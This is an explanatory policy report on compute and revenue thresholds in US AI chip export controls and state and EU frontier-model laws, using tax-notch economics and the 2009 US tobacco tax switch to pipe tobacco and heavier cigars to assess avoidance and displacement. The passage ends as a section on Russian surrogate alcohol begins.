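# Exemptions and thresholds in AI compute and model-weight rules: do they encourage evasion?

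## What AI compute and model-weight rules cover and leave out

Governments regulate the most capable AI systems partly through the inputs used to make them. The United States requires a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The European Union and several American states place duties on companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation. Almost all of these rules apply only past a numerical threshold, and many also exempt some product, use or kind of company. The thresholds and exemptions keep down the cost of the rules, but anyone who would rather not comply can use them to work out what to build, buy or rent instead. Tax authorities and drug agencies have faced this problem for far longer than chip regulators.

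### Weights, training compute and export licences

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them little by little, using enormous quantities of text, images or other data, until the model predicts well. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model or train it further. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

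Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the way computers store numbers with fractions). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Rules on chips are mostly based on performance, while rules on models are based on training compute.

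AI computation runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. Exporting the fastest of these chips requires a licence, which is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the items that need a licence and decides on applications. It may start by presuming approval or denial, or judge case by case, so the licence requirement for a "controlled" chip can be anything from a formality to nearly a ban. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export a controlled item without applying.

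### How the United States measures a chip

US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (National Law Review, 2026). The formula doubles the rate because each step combines a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number.

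Take the H100, a widely used AI chip. NVIDIA, its maker, lists it at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without the shortcut the speed is half as high, about 989.5 trillion, and this is the figure that goes into the formula:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the score is again 15,832. Weighting by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

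The main US threshold for a single chip is 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in 2023 because buyers could otherwise get the same total computing power by using more, smaller chips.

The number of operations a chip performs equals its speed multiplied by its running time. One H100 at its full 16-bit speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, a common threshold in rules on AI models. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months, and longer in practice because no real training run keeps every chip at its theoretical peak.

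### Why regulators count compute

Regulators worry about what a model can do, which nobody can measure before the model exists, but a figure for its compute is available earlier. As developers increase compute, data and model size, a model's error on unfamiliar data falls in a fairly regular way. Practical abilities also grow, though less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites OpenAI's language model GPT-3, early versions of which scored close to zero at arithmetic before the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

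Legislators have other reasons to base thresholds on compute. Developers cannot train a model without it, they can estimate how much they will use before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the statute having to name them.

The weakness of training compute as a measure is that its relation to ability keeps changing. The same article cites estimates that improvements in training methods are equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that models now gain much of their ability from computation done while they work on an answer, which training compute does not count. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from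 the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards they need.

### The rules in December 2026

The US chip controls date from October 2022 and took their present form a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a chip now needs a licence if it crosses either the speed threshold or the density threshold. Licence applications for China usually faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips below two higher thresholds. The H100 is below both, so it still needs a licence for China, but an exporter who meets the conditions has some prospect of getting one.

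The newest US rule concerns remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and its threshold is 12 million TPP in total. The National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s. The amount of compute below the threshold is not trivial, because 758 H100s running at full 16-bit speed would pass the European Union's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

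The same rule removed a US export control on model weights. BIS had created that control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme it never enforced. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the control as covering closed-weight models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control's removal among the November changes.

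Laws on developers, by contrast, forbid little and mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a system for reporting serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the law counts later modifications of a model towards the compute threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue over $500 million according to BillTrack50. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

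| Rule | What it measures, and the line | What it leaves out | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | Speed of one chip, 4,800 TPP; or performance density | Slower and less dense chips; telecommunications equipment | In force | Mondaq; Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) |
| US licence review for China and Macau | Speed below 21,000 TPP and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | No chip is exempt; those below both lines get case-by-case review instead of presumed denial | In force since 15 January 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
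| US rule on remote access | Computing power that foreign data centres provide to companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries: more than 12,000,000 TPP | Smaller amounts; commercial recommender systems; data centres inside the United States | In force since 19 November 2026 | National Law Review; Holland & Knight |
| US licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | The same chips as in the first row | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the sales | In force since 19 November 2026 | Morrison Foerster |
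| US export control on model weights | Training compute: more than 10^26 operations | Open-weight models | Never enforced; removed November 2026 | Congressional Research Service; Holland & Knight |
| EU AI Act, presumption of "systemic risk" | Training compute: more than 10^25 FLOP | Models below the line, unless regulators single them out | In force | Ansari |
| California SB 53 | Training compute: more than 10^26 operations; for the heaviest duties also revenue over $500 million | Models below the compute line; smaller companies, from the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 | Orrick; BillTrack50 |
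| New York RAISE Act | Revenue of frontier developers: over $500 million | Smaller companies | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covers large frontier developers, on a similar pattern | Smaller companies | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The Paypers |

### Three kinds of gap

The simplest kind of gap is a numerical threshold. Anything below it is exempt or less restricted, regardless of who owns it or what it is for. A regulator can often tell from a chip's specifications whether it falls below the threshold, and a designer can use the same check to keep the next chip under it.

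An exempt product or use is harder to police. The remote-access rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products and posts for online shops and social networks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it does so because such systems "do not pose the same national security threat". That may well be true of the software, but the chips that run it can also train a language model, so how well the exemption works depends on someone knowing how the data centre uses them after the sale.

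The rules also exempt some persons and firms. A company with an American parent can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company cannot. In California, a developer with revenue of $400 million is exempt from duties that one with $600 million must meet. These exemptions are most open to evasion through corporate structure, because they depend on who owns a firm and who is really buying.

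What a rule covers depends partly on whether it applies when any one of its thresholds is crossed or only when all of them are. The chip controls apply if a product crosses either the speed threshold or the density threshold, so a designer has to stay under both to avoid the controls. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying under either one.

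Some gaps come from the law's limited reach rather than a deliberate choice. Export controls govern exports, and a chip in a Texas data centre has not left the country. The National Law Review points out that the remote-access rule therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents that chip.

### Why legislators want the gaps

Most of these gaps are deliberate. Each controlled item requires an application, a review or a report, and most items would turn out to be harmless. Small companies and university laboratories are least able to handle this work. California's legislature chose to spare them for now, but its findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

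Trade is the other major reason. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people argue looser chip controls would help American firms compete and keep Chinese customers dependent on them, while opponents say the sales would fill the gaps that hold China back. BIS also considered ordinary commerce when it left telecommunications equipment out of the chip controls.

In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers that contain a single controlled chip, provided nobody had put the chip there to get round the licence requirement. BIS refused, saying the wider rule was necessary to stop exporters from evading the controls by putting chips inside larger products.

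### Avoidance, evasion and displacement

Suppose a town bars lorries over 7.5 tonnes from a narrow street because they shake the old houses, but exempts farm vehicles of any weight. A haulage firm buys 7.4-tonne lorries and sends two where it used to send one. This is avoidance, which means lawfully staying outside the rule. A driver who takes a 12-tonne lorry through at night with a false weight plate commits evasion, which means breaking the rule and hiding the breach.

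Displacement depends on the effect on the houses rather than the drivers' behaviour. If the 7.4-tonne lorries shake the walls as badly as the old traffic did, the harm has moved from a controlled vehicle to an exempt one. If they barely shake the walls, the rule has worked even though the firm avoided it.

Both lawful avoidance and illegal evasion occur with chips. The Congressional Research Service describes how Nvidia and AMD lawfully adjusted chips for China to fall just below the US thresholds, and how Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty over illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Whether conduct is lawful is sometimes disputed. WilmerHale notes that BIS once advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules. In November 2026, BIS said that some such arrangements had needed a licence all along.

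Suppose that before the limit, 100 heavy lorries and 10 exempt farm tractors used the street each day, each doing the same damage. If the lorries disappear and the number of tractors stays at 10, the exemption has only left a little existing harm in place. If hauliers start hitching their trailers to tractors and the number rises to 70, the exemption has led to 60 extra tractor trips a day, and the limit has removed 40 damaging trips instead of a possible 100. If the number reaches 110, the limit has not reduced the damage at all.

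Each gap in the table may simply leave some harm unaddressed, or it may encourage people to shift harmful activity into the gap. Counting what passes through a gap cannot distinguish the two, because some of it would have happened without any rule. Chinese companies, for example, would have bought some slower chips anyway. Assessing the shift requires knowing how many more they bought because they couldn't get the faster ones, and how much of the work they could still do with them. Shifts are also hard to identify under training-compute thresholds, because better methods let developers build capable models below a fixed threshold even when they aren't trying to avoid it.

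## How an exemption or threshold changes behaviour

A threshold gives anyone who had planned to go slightly past it a reason to stop there. Going past it now brings an extra burden, while stopping means giving up only the last part of the project.

### The calculation at a threshold

Take a developer that plans a training run of size x, above a threshold T. V(x) is what the finished model would be worth to the developer after paying for the training, and V(T) is what a model trained exactly at the threshold would be worth. K is the cost of complying with the rule: staff, audits, delay, and whatever the developer expects to lose by publishing things it would rather keep private. If the developer goes ahead it gets V(x) − K, and if it stops at the line it gets V(T). It stays below when

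V(x) − K < V(T), which is the same as V(x) − V(T) < K.

Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, because all of K applies as soon as the run crosses T. Most income taxes avoid notches by charging the higher rate only on income above each threshold.

In an invented example, a model's value is $100 million × log10(C / 10^24), where C is its training compute in FLOP. Every tenfold increase in compute adds $100 million, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is worth $200 million. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and compliance costs $10 million, a developer is indifferent between complying and staying just below the threshold when its planned model would be worth $210 million. That model would take 10^26.1 FLOP, or about 1.26 × 10^26. Developers planning runs between the threshold and that point do better by shrinking them to just below the threshold. If compliance costs $30 million, the point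 rises to 10^26.3 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^26.

| Planned run (FLOP) | Value of the model | Loss from stopping at 10^26 | Choice if K is $10 million | Choice if K is $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $204 million | $4 million | Stop at the line | Stop at the line |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $218 million | $18 million | Comply | Stop at the line |
| 3 × 10^26 | $248 million | $48 million | Comply | Comply |
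| 10^27 | $300 million | $100 million | Comply | Comply |

The loss from stopping at the line grows with the size of the planned run, but the cost K stays the same. Bunching is therefore local. An unusual number of runs gather at the line, a gap opens just above it, and much larger projects go ahead as before. If planned runs were spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) between 10^26 and 10^27, a $10 million cost would lead developers to shrink a tenth of them to the line, and a $30 million cost three tenths.

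Costs that grow with the project affect projects further above the threshold than fixed costs do. A levy of 20% on the whole value of any model above the threshold would lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Requiring an export licence that the government will almost certainly refuse has a stronger effect, because the exporter loses the entire sale. The exporter can then have reason to reduce a product to the threshold however far above it the product was, provided the reduced version still finds buyers.

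### What people do at real thresholds

Pakistan's income tax gave economists an unusually clear view of notches. Each bracket had a single rate that applied to a person's whole income, so tax bills jumped at every boundary. For illustration, if the rate were 5% on incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 7.5% on higher incomes, someone who earned 100,000 would keep 95,000. Someone who earned 102,000 would keep only 94,350, and would have to earn about 102,700 to keep 95,000. It makes no sense to earn an amount between 100,000 and 102,700, because cutting back to 100,000 would leave a person with more money and more free time.

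*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) examined the tax records of everyone who filed in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. It found clear bunching below the income boundaries where tax bills jump, and missing taxpayers above them. But about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed stayed in ranges just above a boundary where earning less would have left them with more money after tax. If nothing had held these people back, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. Inexperience seems to explain part of it, since people who had filed before made the mistake less often. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford a lawyer to read the statute, so ignorance will probably hold back few frontier developers.

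The best-known threshold for firms is in France. Firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties, and in tax records the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduce GDP by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the drop and estimated a one-off cost of about a year's average salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%. The difference matters because a one-off cost mainly deters firms near the threshold, whereas a tax on every worker also shrinks firms far above it.

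Some of the French firms that reported fewer than 50 employees actually had 50 or more. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) counted employees from social security records, which employers cannot easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer workers than they had rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Some firms with more than 70 employees apparently declared 49. The declared headcount generally had no effect on a firm's tax bill, so the tax authorities did not check it, and a false figure carried almost no penalty. Yet compliance was correlated with the declared headcount. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump where the real headcount did.

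Garicano and colleagues had also tried the social security data. They saw a fainter jump there but reached similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on how few firms have well over 50 employees, not on the spike. The total cost is still disputed, but a good part of the French bunching looks like evasion by firms that grew and hid it. Developers calculate their own training compute, so a cluster of models declared just under 10^26 FLOP would raise the same doubt about whether the declared figures were accurate.

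Evidence from Finland suggests that a threshold can reduce the number of firms far above it, as well as just above it. Until 2009, Finnish firms paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their annual depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their buildings and equipment) exceeded €50,500. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, found that this jump in the tax rate had reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%. The shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. They argue that a firm that holds back one year starts the next from a lower base, so the missed growth accumulates.

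In a simplified version of their model, 10% of small firms grow past the threshold each year and 10% of large firms shrink back below it, so in the long run half of all firms are large. If the threshold deters a fifth of the small firms that would have crossed it, only 8% cross each year. The share of large firms then settles at 8 / (8 + 10), or about 44%, even though the rule doesn't affect the growth of firms that are already large.

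Staying under a threshold probably has a more lasting effect when the threshold is based on revenue than when it is based on compute. A company that keeps its revenue under $500 million this year starts the next smaller than it could have been, but a developer can follow a training run of 10^26 FLOP with one of 10^27 as soon as it has the chips and money.

### Exempt products and the conditions for displacement

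Tax lines between types of product produce bunching too. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) treats a product as a bundle of characteristics, such as a vehicle's style and carrying capacity. When the tax category depends on one characteristic, a manufacturer can alter that characteristic just enough to change the category while keeping most of what buyers want. The paper calls this "tax-driven product innovation".

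American arrow makers avoided an excise tax on shafts of 18 inches or longer by making arrows of 17.9 inches. In Indonesia, where motorcycles were taxed less than cars, manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon went on sale. The shorter arrow is a near-perfect substitute for the longer one, but the eight-seat motorcycle is presumably much worse than a car. People bought it anyway because the tax difference made up for the discomfort.

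A buyer's decision to switch to an exempt product comes down to four quantities. Call the advantage of being exempt A: it is whatever the rule adds to the cost of the controlled item. Against it stand D, the value the buyer loses because the exempt product is worse; S, the cost of switching, such as rewriting software; and p × F, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if it happens. Switching pays when

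D + S + pF < A.

Suppose a data-centre operator would gain $50,000 from each restricted chip after paying for it. It would gain $30,000 from the nearest exempt chip, less $5,000 per chip to adapt the software. Switching is lawful and carries no penalty, so it would reduce the operator's gain by $25,000 per chip. If the rule adds a fee of $10,000 per chip, the operator pays it and keeps buying the restricted chip. If the fee is $40,000, the operator switches. If the government refuses the licence altogether, the operator would lose the full $50,000 from the restricted chip, so it again switches and keeps a gain of $25,000. The operator would give up, and the rule would stop the activity, only if adapting the software cost more than $30,000 per chip.

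A refusal can lead buyers to accept substitutes that they would never have accepted just to save a modest fee. A regulator that wants to stop an activity, not just tax it, therefore has to consider fairly poor substitutes as well as close ones.

Exemptions for a particular use can be weaker. An operator that obtains restricted chips for a recommender system and then secretly trains a language model on them has the chip it wanted. D is zero and S is close to zero, so only the expected penalty deters it. If the operator sees a 5% chance of losing $200,000 per chip, the expected penalty is $10,000, well below the $50,000 gain. The French firms that declared 49 employees had even less to deter them, because they would have lost almost nothing if an inspector had found out.

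Exemptions for certain kinds of people or firms encourage others to relabel themselves to qualify. Pakistan taxed people at self-employed rates if more than half of their income came from self-employment, and at the lower rates for wage earners otherwise. Kleven and Waseem found an excess of taxpayers just below the halfway mark and a shortage just above it. These people had shifted income from self-employment to wages, in some cases perhaps without changing their work.

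### How much harm a rule prevents

Displacement can be large and still leave a rule worth having, because the exempt product may do less harm. If R is the fall in controlled use, E the extra exempt use that the rule causes, and h the harm of one exempt unit relative to one controlled unit, then

net prevention = (R − E × h) / R.

If controlled use falls by 100 units and 60 units reappear in an exempt form that is 80% as harmful, the displaced harm is 60 × 0.8 = 48. The rule has therefore prevented 52% of the harm it would have prevented with no displacement. In the earlier lorry example, each tractor trip did as much damage as a lorry trip, so h was 1 and that share was 40%.

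If a chip is 80% as fast and buyers purchase a quarter more to make up for it, the 60 units become 75, the displaced harm rises from 48 to 60, and net prevention falls to 40%. Smuggling also lowers net prevention. If legal sales fall by 100 but 20 controlled units arrive by illegal routes, the true fall is 80, and subtracting the original displaced harm of 48 leaves net prevention of 32%.

Net prevention can also be negative. If 90 of the 100 units reappear in a form that is 20% more harmful, perhaps because the exempt version has no safeguards or records, harm rises by 8%.

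The estimate is very sensitive to quantities that regulators seldom know well. If between 40 and 80 units reappear, and each is between half as harmful and fully as harmful, net prevention could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Sales figures for exempt products help estimate E, but only after subtracting what people would have bought anyway. They don't measure h, which depends on what people do with the product. Researchers studying taxes on tobacco, alcohol and diesel can often measure both E and h.

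### When firms shrink too little or too much

Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that an exemption can lead too few firms to shrink to qualify, as well as too many, which is the usual complaint. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) starts from the observation that small exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. The evidence it cites includes work by Becker and Henderson suggesting that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality suffered. It also cites Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, who showed that firms stayed small to avoid stricter reporting under securities law.

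In Kaplow's model, firms differ in efficiency, and the regulator observes each firm's output but not its efficiency. Each unit of output harms outsiders, and regulation reduces that harm without eliminating it. Complying costs a firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Firms that produce no more than a set quantity are exempt. The most efficient firms produce well above that quantity and comply. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly that quantity, and the least efficient produce less, as they would without any rule. Some exempt firms would not operate if they had to comply.

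A firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption earns the same profit either way, after counting the compliance costs it would save and the sales it would give up by shrinking. For society, the choice changes only the harm to outsiders. That harm is the firm's output times the harm per unit, and shrinking means less output but more harm per unit than complying.

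Suppose the firm would make 100 tonnes under regulation, doing $5 of harm per tonne, or 50 tonnes while exempt, doing $8 of harm per tonne. Shrinking would reduce the total harm from $500 to $400 and cost this firm nothing. But the incentive to shrink is too weak for a slightly more efficient competitor that earns $20 more by staying large. It will stay large, even though shrinking would spare outsiders about $100. If exempt production did $12 of harm per tonne, shrinking would raise the total harm from $500 to $600. The incentive would then be too strong, because a firm that gained $20 by shrinking would impose $100 of extra harm on others.

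Shrinking to avoid regulation does less harm than complying only if it cuts the firm's output by a larger proportion than regulation would have cut the harm per tonne. Output falls by 50% in both cases, while regulation would have cut the harm per tonne by 37.5% in the first ($8 to $5) and by about 58% in the second ($12 to $5). The same test is rather unfavourable to the invented training threshold. With a compliance cost of $10 million, the developer that shrinks most goes from 1.26 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP, a reduction of 21%. If harm were proportional to compute, shrinking would do less harm than complying only if compliance would have cut the harm by less than 21%. With a cost of $30 million, the largest reduction in compute is 50%, so the limit rises to 50%. Each developer that bunches therefore does the most damage when compliance is cheap and effective, though fewer developers bunch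 when compliance is cheap.

In the model, a regulation can do good even when no firm is subject to it, if all the large firms shrink to the threshold and their total harm falls. High compliance costs also do not necessarily justify a higher threshold. Firms that shrink in response to a higher threshold avoid those costs, but the marginal firm loses exactly as much profit on the sales it gives up. This weakens the common argument that a rule should exempt small firms simply because compliance is expensive, although compliance costs still matter indirectly because they change which firms are at the margin.

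Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, are more favourable to exemptions. In their model the government bears a fixed cost for every firm it taxes, and it can be right to exempt a sizable number of small firms even though medium-sized firms shrink to qualify. But the model leaves out the important possibility that firms split up for tax purposes. Kaplow's firms likewise choose only how much to produce. A real company may be able to set up two subsidiaries, or place two orders, each below the threshold, without reducing its total output. The benefit that Kaplow finds in shrinking would then disappear.

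Two of Kaplow's other assumptions fit AI badly. Kaplow assumes that twice the output does twice the harm, which is reasonable for smoke, but an AI model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is not equivalent to two models trained with 10^26 FLOP each. If only the larger model can help with some dangerous task, stopping at the threshold prevents nearly all of that harm, but if both sizes can, it prevents almost none. Kaplow also assumes that the harm per unit stays fixed, whereas the harm done by a given amount of compute changes as training methods improve.

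Polluters also do not usually want to pollute, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model or a chip will look for an exempt one that still serves the purpose. The people who switch to an exempt product after a rule takes effect may therefore be more dangerous than its ordinary users, in which case a value of h estimated from ordinary users would be too low.

The number of firms also matters. Kaplow's model assumes many producers, each choosing its own output and none able to affect the price, but a handful of companies design most AI chips. When one of them brings a single product down to the threshold, thousands of buyers gain an exempt option at once, including buyers who could not have designed a chip themselves.

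## Evidence from taxes on tobacco, alcohol and diesel

Excise taxes, which governments charge on particular goods, produce better records than export bans do. Tax offices record the pounds of tobacco and gallons of fuel they tax, so when the tax rises on one product and stays low on a nearly identical one, researchers can see buyers switch from one to the other.

### Pipe tobacco and heavier cigars

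In 2009 the US Congress raised tobacco taxes in a law on children's health insurance. Some smokers had been using rolling tobacco and small cigars as cheaper substitutes for factory-made cigarettes, so the law set similar rates for all three. It taxed pipe tobacco and cheap large cigars much less. These rates are from *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

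| Product | Tax before April 2009 | Tax afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, per thousand | $19.50 | $50.33 |
| Roll-your-own tobacco, per pound | $1.10 | $24.78 |
| Pipe tobacco, per pound | $1.10 | $2.83 |
| Small cigars, per thousand | $1.83 | $50.33 |
| Large cigars, per thousand | 20.72% of the manufacturer's price, at most $48.75 | 52.75% of the manufacturer's price, at most $402.60 |

Until then, pipe tobacco had no tax advantage over roll-your-own tobacco. Afterwards, the tax on roll-your-own was about $22 a pound higher. A carton of 200 home-made cigarettes takes roughly 0.4 pounds of tobacco, so using pipe tobacco saved almost $9 in tax.

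The tax code made the switch easy because it defines pipe and roll-your-own tobacco by their appearance, type, packaging, labelling and likely use. It sets no standard for moisture, cut or variety of leaf. GAO approached 15 makers of pipe tobacco, and the three that agreed to talk all said they had switched from roll-your-own tobacco to stay competitive. One had changed the cut and the label, though its representative conceded there was no real difference between the two products. Another manufacturer printed three-letter codes on its pipe tobacco to show which cigarette it resembled, such as MRD for Marlboro Red.

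Cigar manufacturers had to change the product itself, but only slightly. The dividing line between small and large cigars is 3 pounds per thousand, or about 1.4 grams each, and many small cigars already weighed close to that. Before the change, a manufacturer selling cigars for $50 per thousand would have paid $1.83 per thousand in tax if they counted as small and $10.36 if they counted as large. After the change, the tax was $50.33 for small cigars, more than the price of the cigars themselves, and $26.38 for large ones. Manufacturers could now lower their tax by making small cigars slightly heavier, which they could do by packing the tobacco more tightly on the same machines. This lowered the tax on any cigar priced below $95.42 per thousand.

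Sales moved at once.

| Product | January 2009 | September 2011 | Fiscal year 2008 | Fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco (pounds) | about 2 million | 315,000 | 19.7 million | 5.2 million |
| Pipe tobacco (pounds) | about 240,000 | over 3 million | 3.2 million | 30.5 million |
| Small cigars | about 430 million | 60 million | 5.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Large cigars | 411 million | over 1 billion | 4.8 billion | 10.3 billion |

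These figures cover pipe tobacco that left factories and customs warehouses, and nobody measured how smokers used it. But pipe smoking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in under three years, and the industry and health groups that GAO interviewed attributed most of the rise in shipments to people rolling cigarettes with pipe tobacco.

Between fiscal years 2008 and 2011, annual sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell by 14.5 million pounds, while those of pipe tobacco rose by 27.3 million. Some of the buyers who made up the difference had presumably switched from factory-made cigarettes. Shops were installing machines costing about $30,000 each that made a carton of cigarettes from pipe tobacco and empty paper tubes in less than ten minutes. GAO staff used one in Maryland to make a carton for about $25, roughly half the price of a discount brand nearby.

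If a cigarette made from pipe tobacco is as harmful as any other, net prevention in loose tobacco was negative, because harm from the lightly taxed product rose by more than harm from the heavily taxed one fell. But loose tobacco is a small part of the market. The combined increase of 12.8 million pounds would make about 6.3 billion cigarettes, only around 2% of the number of factory cigarettes Americans bought in 2011. The 2009 law may well have reduced smoking overall, since it also raised the tax on factory cigarettes by 158%.

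Combined sales of small and large cigars rose by about 10% between the same two years, but they had been growing quickly before the tax change, and at that pace they would have risen by roughly 30%. So the higher taxes probably held back cigar sales, even though most small cigars became large ones.

#### The cost in revenue

GAO estimated the lost revenue by projecting what sales would have been if nobody had switched products. The projection allowed for higher prices reducing sales, assuming that a 10% price rise would cut them by 3% to 6%. GAO then calculated the tax due on the projected sales and subtracted what the Treasury had collected. The estimated loss from April 2009 to September 2011 was between $615 million and $1.1 billion. This excludes any shift from factory-made cigarettes, which would increase the loss.

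Even so, government revenue from roll-your-own and pipe tobacco rose from $25.5 million in fiscal year 2008 to about $228 million a year. On GAO's figures, this was between 54% and 69% of what the same taxes would have raised without the switch. The tax was therefore more successful at raising money than at serving the health goal of making smokers of cheap cigarettes pay more.

GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2014) put the losses up to February 2014 at $2.6 to $3.7 billion. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) covered four and a half more years, to September 2018, but put them at $2.5 to $3.9 billion. Losses would have kept growing while the lower-taxed products still dominated their markets, so the two sets of estimates must rest on different data or assumptions. The shift to lower-taxed products is beyond doubt, but the dollar estimates are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

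#### Why the gap stayed open

The Treasury tried to distinguish the two kinds of tobacco. In June 2009 it required the words "pipe tobacco" on the packet wherever the brand name appeared, and forbade packaging that suggested any other use, but sales kept shifting. In 2010 it asked for comments on physical standards such as the width of the cut, and companies disagreed about nearly all of them. Some pointed out that customers could get around a rule on width by grinding the tobacco with a kitchen appliance. The Treasury also decided that shops with cigarette machines were manufacturers and owed tax as such, but a machine maker sued and a court suspended the ruling. The Treasury could do even less about cigars, because adding weight to a cigar is a legitimate change to a product and the agency has no authority to undo its effect on the tax.

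Manufacturers that relabelled their tobacco avoided restrictions on flavours, sales and distribution as well as the tax. In 2012 the Food and Drug Administration applied these restrictions to cigarettes and roll-your-own tobacco but did not yet regulate pipe tobacco or cigars.

GAO suggested in 2012 that Congress consider equal rates for the two kinds of loose tobacco. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025) found that the generally lower-taxed products still led their markets and that Congress had passed nothing to narrow the difference as of July 2025. Raising the pipe-tobacco rate to match would bring in at least $1.5 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Meanwhile, more consumers are choosing e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, which the federal government doesn't tax.

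### Cologne and medicinal tinctures in Russia

Russia charged excise duty on vodka but not on the alcohol in colognes, aftershaves and many medicinal tinctures. Their makers declared them as cosmetics or medicines, but some people drank them. Public-health researchers call such liquids non-beverage alcohol or surrogates.

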